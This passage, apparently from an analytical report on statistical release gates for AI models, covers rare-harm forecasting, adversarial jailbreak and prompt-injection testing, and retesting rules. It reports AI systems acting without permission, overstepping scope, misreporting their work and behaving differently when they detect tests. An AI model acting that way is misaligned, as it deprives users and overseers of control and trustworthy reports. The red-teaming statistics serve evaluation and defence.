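4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

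The straight line implies that the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 would be only 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

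Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect such a line. Far enough out, the upper tails of many distributions resemble one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution. It is an empirical question whether a few hundred prompts reach that far into the tail.

The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, usually measuring risk as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts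 as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, any answer containing a telltale keyword counted as harmful. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5.

In the main experiment, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest. A gate that passed every model whose forecast fell below a limit might therefore pass a model slightly above that limit about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues don't attach uncertainty estimates to their forecasts, so no sample size is guaranteed to reduce this to 10%. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

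Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure each prompt's risk and then predicting the worst case among unseen prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random, so most of the unseen prompts were new wordings of requests they had already measured.

### Certain limits for a single prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, criticize such estimates for lacking guarantees. They begin with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval from 1934. For n answers with no harm, the upper end of a 95% interval follows from the same formula as the rule of three, with 2.5% in place of 5%:

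1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

This gives a stated consumer's risk, here 2.5%, for one prompt, but it doesn't reduce the sampling needed. In the experiments, each test was limited to a total of 1,000 words or word fragments, and the upper limits for prompts with no observed harm ran from 3.8% to 28.4%. Those limits imply between 11 and 95 answers per prompt. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 370,000 answers to a single prompt.

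The researchers' main contribution is a lower limit on the harmful-output rate. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every word, and the exact probability of each branch can be calculated from the model's probabilities for each word. The algorithm searches for harmful branches, guided by the model's internal activity, and adds up their probabilities. If the judge's labels are right and an answer that has turned harmful stays harmful whatever follows, the true rate is at least this total, even if the guidance is poor. For a request to Llama-3.2-3B about making a bomb, the search proved a rate of at least 6 in 10 million, while plain sampling on the same budget found no harmful answers.

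A proven lower limit can only be grounds for rejecting a model, because the search may have missed other harmful branches. To prove an upper limit of one in 100,000, the search would have to show that 99.999% of the probability leads to harmless answers. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also explores the possible answers systematically and computes bounds that hold with certainty. The more evenly a model spreads its probability over long answers, the more answers such a search has to cover.

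In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit on how many times a model can answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe. They build on conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to control how often such limits are wrong for new prompts of the same kind. This control over errors is closer to a consumer's risk than a forecast is. But if the limits hold for 90% of prompts, the other 10% can produce unsafe output much sooner than predicted, so the method doesn't cap the average rate anywhere near one in 100,000.

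### Putting the sample where the harm is likely

For tail risks, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means testing some parts of the traffic more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling afterward. Unlike the forecasts, this method can hold the consumer's risk to a stated level.

Suppose a classifier flags one message in 1,000 as concerning weapons, and the model gives dangerous help with weapons only in reply to flagged messages. An overall limit of one in 100,000 then equals a limit of 1% among replies to flagged messages, and 300 such replies with no dangerous help rule out a rate of 1% or more at a consumer's risk of 5%. The developer has to run the classifier on about 300,000 past messages to find 300 for the test, but it has to generate and grade only 300 answers, few enough for experts to read.

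The result depends on what the classifier misses. If it misses a fifth of the dangerous requests and the model responds to them as it does to the rest, the testers can compensate by grading 375 answers. This correction doesn't cover a harm that arises in messages nobody thought to include, and checking the remaining traffic directly for a rate of one in a million would again take 3 million clean outputs. Still, a developer can publish the definition of the group and let outside experts look for requests it leaves out, which is easier than asking them to judge the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

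## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Every method so far, including those for very rare harms, relies on drawing uses at random from some population. But people who want a harmful answer try the released model, notice what it refuses, and change their requests until one works. They are like a factory's customer who can search the whole lot for defective pieces and use only those. A lower defect rate makes the search longer, but the customer can still succeed as long as one defective piece remains.

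### Why the guarantee covers only the inputs sampled

The OC curve gives the chance of acceptance for a given harmful-output rate in the distribution that the testers sampled. Attackers use a different distribution, and they choose it after the release, when the test is over. Suppose a model's harmful-output rate is 0.05% in ordinary use, and 1% of its traffic comes from attackers who succeed 30% of the time:

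| | Share of traffic | Harmful-output rate | Harmful outputs per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 99% | 0.05% | 495 |
| Hostile use | 1% | 30% | 3,000 |
| All use | 100% | 0.35% | 3,495 |

The overall rate is seven times the ordinary rate, and attackers account for 86% of the harmful outputs. If the testers sample only ordinary prompts, the model passes the running plan 99.5% of the time, whatever the attackers do. If hostile traffic doubled to 2%, the overall rate would be 0.65%, above the rejectable rate, and the model would still pass just as often.

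Sampling recent real traffic helps because some of it comes from attackers. About 13 of the 1,336 uses would be hostile, and a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.35% would pass only 31% of the time. But those attackers wrote their messages for the previous model. If the developer has since trained the new model to resist them, perhaps only 3% still work. The rate in the test is then 0.08%, and the model passes 98% of the time. Once attackers find replacements that work 30% of the time, the rate returns to 0.35%.

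An experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives an idea of how much attackers can gain by adapting. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* concerns attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. The agent ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the test's tasks, and the strongest of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated workplaces that the team hadn't used when writing them. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

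Newer statistical methods also depend on a stable source of inputs. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give developers a rule for stopping testing once they can be confident, to a chosen level, that the next use has only a small chance of revealing a new kind of failure. They prove that this chance cannot rise as testing continues, because each failure found becomes a known one. The basic guarantee requires test inputs from a fixed deployment distribution. An extension allows test inputs from a different distribution if the differences between the two are known. After release, attackers who look for new failures can raise the chance that the next use reveals one.

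Forecasts of harmful outputs per day have the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of uses and cautions that this is a first approximation that doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behavior.

### If deployment differs from the test by a limited amount

A guarantee is still possible if the testers can limit how much the inputs change. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing input x in the test, Q(x) its probability in deployment, and θ(x) the chance that the model answers it harmfully. Suppose no input is more than Γ times as common in deployment as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ Γ × P(x) for every x. Then

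deployed rate = Σ Q(x) × θ(x) ≤ Γ × Σ P(x) × θ(x) = Γp.

A model with a deployed rate of p2 therefore has a rate of at least p2/Γ in the test. If the testers use p2/Γ as the plan's rejectable rate, the consumer's risk of 10% also holds for deployment.

This makes the test harder to pass or more expensive. The testers can keep the acceptable rate at 0.1%, which brings the two rates closer together, or divide both rates by Γ:

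| Γ | Rejectable rate in the test | Plan if the acceptable rate stays at 0.1% | Plan if both rates are divided by Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | n = 1,336, c = 3 | n = 1,336, c = 3 |
| 2 | 0.25% | n ≈ 6,160, c = 10 | n ≈ 2,670, c = 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.2% | n ≈ 12,400, c = 18 | n ≈ 3,340, c = 3 |
| 5 | 0.1% | impossible | n ≈ 6,680, c = 3 |
| 100 | 0.005% | impossible | n ≈ 133,600, c = 3 |

The plans in the last column need fewer outputs, but a model has to be Γ times better to pass them reliably.

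A small Γ may be realistic for ordinary changes in how people use a model. Williams and colleagues estimated that changes in users' conversations alone would have caused forecasting errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. But that factor compares average rates, and some kinds of input could have become much more common without changing the average by that much, so it is a rough guide to Γ and not an upper limit.

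A new attack removes the limit altogether. If an attack makes up 0.01% of the test traffic and 1% of later traffic, Γ is at least 100. If nobody had thought of the attack when the testers drew their sample, P(x) is zero or close to it, and no useful Γ exists. Testers could instead compare broad kinds of message, such as requests about weapons, which people have always sent, but this works only if every message of a kind carries about the same risk. Experiments by Angell and colleagues contradict that assumption, since an ordinary rewording could raise the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

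Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general bound for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Applied to a single model, a version of it becomes

deployed rate ≤ Γp + u,

where Γ now covers only inputs that could have appeared in the test, and u is the share of deployed uses whose inputs could not. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every input of the second kind leads to harm. In the example above, if the hostile 1% of traffic is entirely new, the bound is about 1.05%, which is true but well above the rejectable rate. To get a bound below 0.5%, the developer would have to know that attacks nobody has invented yet will make up less than 0.5% of the traffic.

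Their theorem can also use an average in place of the largest ratio, so that a few inputs that become far more common don't make the bound useless. But this makes the bound much looser at low rates. If the average is over squared ratios, the square root of p replaces p, and a test rate of 0.05% can't give a bound below 2.2%. A bound of 0.5% would require a test rate of one in 40,000 or lower, even if deployment were identical to the test.

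The Γ argument is therefore useful for changes that a developer can predict or control, such as a launch in a new country or a larger share of business customers. An attacker, however, has a strong incentive to exceed whatever Γ the developer chose.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Testers can also measure attacks directly. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publishes current results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Two of its benchmarks measure how often attacks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Some of the attacks use a single message and others a whole conversation. The company collects attacks through public contests and keeps the benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. Its reports for three models released in November 2026 give these chances of success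 per attempt:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

It would be a mistake to compare these figures with the running plan's 0.5%, because every input here is an attack. They also describe only one attempt, and few determined attackers stop after one. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with probability

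1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 76%.

But attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get past the safeguards than others. An average of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance on each attempt, or that 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, 100 attempts are no better than one. The beta-binomial distribution covers the cases in between, with ρ now measuring how strongly attempts at the same request resemble each other:

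| Attempts at one request | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 76% | 28% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 45% | 19% | 1.4% |

Two models with the same published rate can therefore offer very different protection against someone who keeps trying.

In CAISI's experiment, a single attempt at each of five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Allowing 25 attempts per task raised the average to 80%. If every task had the same 57% chance and attempts were independent, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The average was lower because some tasks were much harder than others.

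Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta distribution to predict success over many attempts from a smaller number. For large N, they find that the share of requests broken within N attempts is approximately

1 − K × N⁻ᵃ,

where a is the first parameter of the beta distribution and K is a constant. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten therefore multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10⁻ᵃ. In the table's ρ = 0.3 column, a is about 0.03, so each tenfold increase breaks only about 7% of the requests that remain.

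The researchers tested this with 159 harmful requests, three automated attack methods and two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12 points because it assumes that a request that withstands all 100 attempts will withstand any number of them.

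They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. According to one of the two graders, the first method had succeeded on 93% of the requests after 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, and the second on 75%. A gate based on single attempts could therefore lead a developer to focus on the less dangerous attack.

These attackers only repeated themselves. A person learns from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first, and anyone who finds a method that works can reuse it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a study of a 2025 contest, reports over 60,000 successes among 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, a rate of a little over 3%. The organizers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its attacks succeeded against the tested agents nearly 100% of the time. The 3% rate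 therefore doesn't indicate how often someone who can copy a working attack will succeed.

The 76% is too high for an attacker who repeats one method on a request the model handles well, and too low for one who learns quickly or copies someone else, so it is neither a safe upper limit nor a good estimate.

### Testing attackers instead of prompts

The plan handles repetition and learning better if each unit is one attacker with a stated attack budget, meaning a limit on attempts, time and skill. The unit counts as harmful if the attacker gets at least one harmful output within the budget. Attempts by one attacker no longer have to be independent, because the plan counts only whether the attacker succeeded.

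Suppose a developer wants to pass models that 2% of attackers can break within eight hours, and to stop models that 10% can break. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the plan is n = 65 and c = 3, so the developer recruits 65 attackers and releases the model if no more than three succeed. This takes up to 520 hours, which a large company can afford. Using the running plan's rates instead would take 1,336 attackers and about 10,700 hours.

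The result applies only to the stated budget. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute could still break every system it tested. A model that took every expert about 7 hours to break would pass with no harmful outputs on a one-hour budget and almost certainly fail on an eight-hour budget. The time also depends on the type of harm. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

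A budget can also be in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organization FAR.AI reports attacking four models under identical conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok 4.5 cost $24 in its weakest subject. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models. A price is easier to compare with an attacker's means than a percentage is. For example, a $300 price would stop few criminals who expected to make thousands from the attack.

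Attack budgets go out of date as tools improve. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in other models automatically, and attackers may get similar help. An expert could accomplish far more in eight hours in 2027 than in 2025, so the budget should specify which AI tools the attackers may use.

A harder problem is whom to recruit. The consumer's risk of 10% holds if the 65 attackers are a random sample from the people the developer is worried about, and nobody has a list of those people. Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026 shows how far a large crowd can be from a random sample:

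| | November 2026 contest |
|---|---|
| Participants | 4,508 |
| Participants with at least one success | 1,179 (26%) |
| Attempts (user messages) | 5.7 million |
| Successes | 157,308 (2.8% of attempts) |
| Models tested | 26 |
| Success rates per attempt, by model | 0.3% to 11.4% |

The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. Most participants (74%) never succeeded, and the rest succeeded 133 times on average. If everyone had sent that average number of messages, each with an independent 2.8% chance of working, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once.

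The participants' efforts were evidently uneven. If each message has an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who gives up after 11 messages has about a 73% chance of never succeeding, so the totals could mean that most people barely tried. They could also mean that a minority were far more skilled, or found methods that worked and reused them. All three are probably true to some extent. Whoever designs a gate would need to know which matters most, because people who gave up after 11 messages never used the stated budget and shouldn't count as attackers who failed.

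The 26% is the share of participants who broke at least one of the 26 models, so the share who broke any particular model can't be higher and may be much lower. For a release gate, the organizers would need to assign participants to one model and make sure each used the full budget.

The participants also chose to take part. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that prizes in a related contest totaled $300,000 and that the company's community has about 15,000 members. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has shrunk because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company now also offers challenges for beginners. The crowd may therefore contain more novices than a group of serious criminals, and it probably leaves out people who would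 rather keep a working attack than submit it for a prize.

Attacker skill could have a large effect on a gate. Suppose experts have a 10% chance of breaking a model within the budget and novices have none. With 65 experts, the model passes the plan 10% of the time. If each of the 65 attackers is equally likely to be an expert or a novice, it passes 59% of the time. A developer could therefore pass more models by recruiting less skilled attackers.

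Attackers who share tips are no longer independent, which increases the design effect. But if real attackers would share tips too, keeping the 65 attackers apart makes the test too easy for the model to pass. One solution is to treat each team as one unit, which requires recruiting many more people.

The safest choice is to recruit people who are probably better than the attackers the developer expects, and to give them more time and information than a real attacker would have. If the model passes, it should do at least as well against weaker attackers. This choice still relies on a judgment about who the attackers will be, and the 10% doesn't include the chance that the judgment is wrong.

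Even with a perfect sample of attackers, the acceptable share of successful attackers depends on how much harm one success can do. If 10,000 people try and 2% succeed, 200 people get a harmful output. That may be tolerable for insults, but even one success is serious for weapons instructions, and one person who publishes a working method can enable most of the others to succeed. For such harms, the testers should allow no successes. If 65 sampled attackers all failed, the testers could rule out a success share above about 4.6% at 95% confidence, but 4.6% of 10,000 people is still 460.

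### What a fixed set of attacks is good for

Most public tests run the same list of attacks against every model rather than recruiting new attackers for each one. This can't establish how safe a model is against people who invent new attacks, but it is good for comparing models. Suppose a developer tries 2,000 attacks on its old model and its new one, and the old model fails 40 and the new one 60. If the attacks were two separate random samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But if both models face the same attacks, the developer can look at just those that broke one model and not the other. If 30 broke only the new model and 10 broke only the old one, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

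The 30 attacks are also useful individually, because each one gets past a protection that the new version has lost. In regression testing, software engineers keep a test for every bug they have fixed and run all the tests before each release to check that no bug has come back. A developer can do the same with attacks, and can set the acceptance number to zero for those it believes it has fixed.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, built the first version of its jailbreak benchmark for such comparisons. It grades a system on ordinary safety prompts, applies widely known attacks, and grades it again with the same evaluators and five-grade scale. In the first results, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, with 29 falling by one grade and six by two. The attacks were public, so anyone could have used them against these systems. A bad result on a fixed set is therefore strong evidence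 against a model, while a good result is only weak evidence in its favor.

The source of the attacks also affects how informative the set is. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and broke each at least once. When the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had broken the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A set collected from weak models can therefore make a moderately robust model look excellent, so testers should collect attacks from the most robust models they can find.

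*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) introduced another comparison of models, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. The index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It includes only harms that nearly everyone condemns. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers.

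The index score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The combined score is sensible for someone choosing a model, but a release gate shouldn't use it. Suppose the score were a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7. One that refused 95% and answered 95% would score 95, although it complied with five times as many harmful requests. A gate needs a separate limit on compliance with harmful requests, so that answering more harmless ones can't offset it.

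The main objection to using a fixed test set as a gate is that passing it soon means little. Attackers move on to new methods, and developers can train against the set once they know it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models already score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. A gate that every new model passes does not help decide which models to release.

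*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case in which a good score did not predict the success of the next attack. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for this product. The attack contained no harmful instructions and relied on decisions the agent made while carrying out an ordinary request. It succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

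By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent runs would exclude a rate above 0.42%, which is below the running plan's rejectable rate. If ten runs of a scenario give almost no more information than one, the limit is 3/72, or 4.2%. Both limits are far below 60%, but the firm's result and Rehberger's can both be correct, because the limits apply only to attacks like the 72 that the firm tried.

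Gray Swan's answer is to keep collecting attacks, and it has run 19 contests since September 2024. But adding harder attacks makes scores from different months difficult to compare, since an unchanged model will appear to get worse. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed set of attacks to compare each version with the last, and having people write a new set against each candidate once its training is finished. CAISI's team needed attacks written for the specific model to raise the attack success rate from 11% to 81%, so only the new set would have revealed that weakness before release.

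## Acting on a pass or a fail

Once the graders have finished, the testers compare the count of harmful outputs with the acceptance number. People can still undo the plan's guarantees by overstating what a pass shows, retesting a failed model until it passes by chance, or changing the model after release without testing it again.

### What each result allows someone to say

The running plan supports only modest claims:

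| Result | The plan supports | The plan doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | "No more than three of 1,336 uses drawn from October's traffic broke our policy." | "The model is safe." |
| Pass | "A model with a rate of 0.5% would pass this test about 10% of the time." | "There is a 90% chance that the rate is below 0.5%." |
| Fail | "A model with a rate of 0.1% would fail this test about 5% of the time." | "There is a 95% chance that the model is bad." |
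| Fail | "The model doesn't qualify for release under this plan." | "The model's rate is above 0.5%." |

A model with a harmful-output rate of 0.2% fails 28% of the time, so a model that fails may have a rate well below 0.5%. An honest developer reports the version tested and the number of attempts when announcing the result, because the 10% applies to a single test.

A fail has to stop the release. If managers override half of the fails, a model with a 0.5% harmful-output rate, which passes 10% of the time, is released 55% of the time (the 10% that pass plus half of the other 90%).

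### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Jain said it fell short in staying within its assigned scope and authorization and in how it reported its work to users.

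The Wall Street Journal broke the story in Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), which adds details from an interview with Jain. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in both areas. It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

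The criterion OpenAI made public was therefore a comparison with the previous model on two kinds of behavior. Jain's statement includes no limit, score or sample size. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the released information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

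Comparing each model with the last one is a good way to catch a sudden rise in the harmful-output rate, but it can miss a slow one. If every release can be 20% worse than the one before without anyone noticing, the rate could be about two and a half times as high after five releases. A fixed rejectable rate prevents this gradual increase.

It was also unclear whether the fail was final. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), called it a delay. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults.

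OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card's summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may well be milder in the new model, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI relaxed its standard.

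### Testing until something passes

A model at the rejectable rate passes the running plan 10% of the time. If the developer can run the test five times, each time with a new sample, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%:

| True harmful-output rate | One test | Best of two | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 43% | 68% | 94% | over 99% |
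| 0.5% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Retesting barely raises a terrible model's chance of passing. It mostly helps mediocre models, such as the one with a 0.3% harmful-output rate, whose chance of passing rises from below 50% to nearly 100%.

A developer can make a model look safer than it is without intending to. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model at different points in its training, tests each on its own sample and releases the one with the fewest harmful outputs. If all ten have a true rate of 0.3%, the lowest count will average about 1.3, so the chosen checkpoint will appear to have a rate of about 0.1%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest count is sensible, because some checkpoints really are better than others, but using the same count to decide whether it passes is a mistake. If the developer tests the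 chosen checkpoint on a new sample, a model with a true rate of 0.3% has its usual 43% chance of passing.

Training a model on the prompts it failed is harder to judge, because the training may fix the general problem or only those prompts. Suppose a model at 0.5% gives seven harmful outputs in the test, and the developer teaches it to refuse those seven prompts but changes nothing else. Its rate in real traffic is practically the same as before, so on new prompts it would pass 10% of the time. On the old prompts, it can do much better. The seven are now harmless, and the other 1,329 are safer than average because each has already drawn one harmless answer. The chance that such a prompt draws a harmful answer the next time is p(1 − ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation between answers to one prompt:

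| ρ | Chance of a harmful answer from each remaining prompt | Chance of passing on the old prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.35% | 32% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the same point about GPT-6.1 Astra to the Science Media Centre. Barez said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily address its cause, so we need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

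### Rules for a second attempt

Forbidding retesting would be too harsh, because developers ought to fix failed models and 5% of models at the acceptable rate fail by chance. But each new attempt needs prompts that the developer hasn't seen. For a chatbot, the tester can easily get these from recent traffic, provided the tester keeps the selected conversations secret and out of the training data.

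OpenAI did something similar when it measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The model scored 100% on a public benchmark, and OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Old prompts are still useful for checking that a repair worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model describes testing it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds as well as running new rounds of automated attacks.

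New prompts stop the developer from training to the test, but they don't change the 41%. For that, the developer and tester need to agree on an error budget, a total consumer's risk for all attempts together. Suppose they keep the total at 10% and give half of whatever remains to each attempt. With the same two rates and a producer's risk of at most 5% per attempt, the plans are roughly:

| Attempt | Share of the 10% budget | Uses | Harmful outputs allowed |
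|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,830 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2,330 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 2,550 | 5 |

The shares never add up to more than 10%, however many attempts there are. The cap holds even if the developer changes the model between attempts, because a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.5% or more has a probability of passing on a new sample no higher than that attempt's share. A developer could get around the rule by renaming the model and claiming a new budget, so the budget should be tied to a planned release or a calendar year.

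The tester also has to log every attempt, including any that somebody declares invalid. Some tests really are invalid. OpenAI (2026) notes in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card that it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Correcting such errors is right, but a developer will look harder for them after a fail than after a pass. If the developer finds a reason to void half its failed tests and reruns each of them until a result stands, a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.5% passes 18% of the time. The fair procedure is to check the setup before anyone sees the count of harmful outputs.

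Decisions based on a pass or a fail are easier to trust when the tester doesn't work for the developer. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should be making that decision, given the financial rewards for having the best model on the market. The halt is some evidence against this argument, since it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Still, we can't infer from one good decision what OpenAI, or a competitor further behind, will do next time.

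Outsiders can also find what the developer's tests miss. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Later that month, as Jackson describes, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because the tests were different, and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have judged Astra too favorably.

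Outside checks may become more common. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but how to make sure the results are useful is still an open question. For a release gate, an outside evaluator would ideally draw the prompts, keep the log and confirm that the version on sale is the one that passed.

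### Why testers can't just extend the sample

Extending the sample only after a fail makes a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose a model gives four harmful outputs in 1,336 uses, one too many, and the developer suggests doubling the sample to 2,672 and allowing eight. Used from the start, a plan with n = 2,672 and c = 8 would be stricter than the running plan at the rejectable rate of 0.5%, passing a model only 8% of the time. But the developer would never have suggested it after a pass. A model at 0.5% therefore has a 14% chance of getting through, either by passing on the first 1,336 uses or by failing there and passing on the full 2,672.

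Stopping early because the results look good also raises the consumer's risk. The running example's plan, with 1,336 uses, and a zero-acceptance plan with 460 uses each have a consumer's risk of 10%. If the testers release a model that produces no harmful outputs in the first 460 uses, and otherwise continue to 1,336, the risk is about 16%.

The OC curve describes the whole testing procedure, including when the testers stop. If they keep extending the sample and recalculating the acceptance number as though each new size had been planned from the start, even a model at exactly 0.5% will eventually pass, because at some point its count will be low enough by chance.

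Testers can stop early at the fourth harmful output without changing the result, because the model has then failed the running plan whatever the rest of the sample contains. At a true rate of 0.5%, they grade about 770 outputs on average instead of 1,336.

### Double and sequential plans

Testers can stop early on good results too, if they write the stopping rule into the plan beforehand and calculate the risks for the whole procedure. NIST describes double sampling plans, in which the first sample can lead to acceptance, rejection or no decision. If there is no decision, the inspector draws a second sample and judges the combined count. For the running example, this double plan works:

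1. Grade 890 uses. Accept the model if at most one is harmful, and reject it if five or more are.
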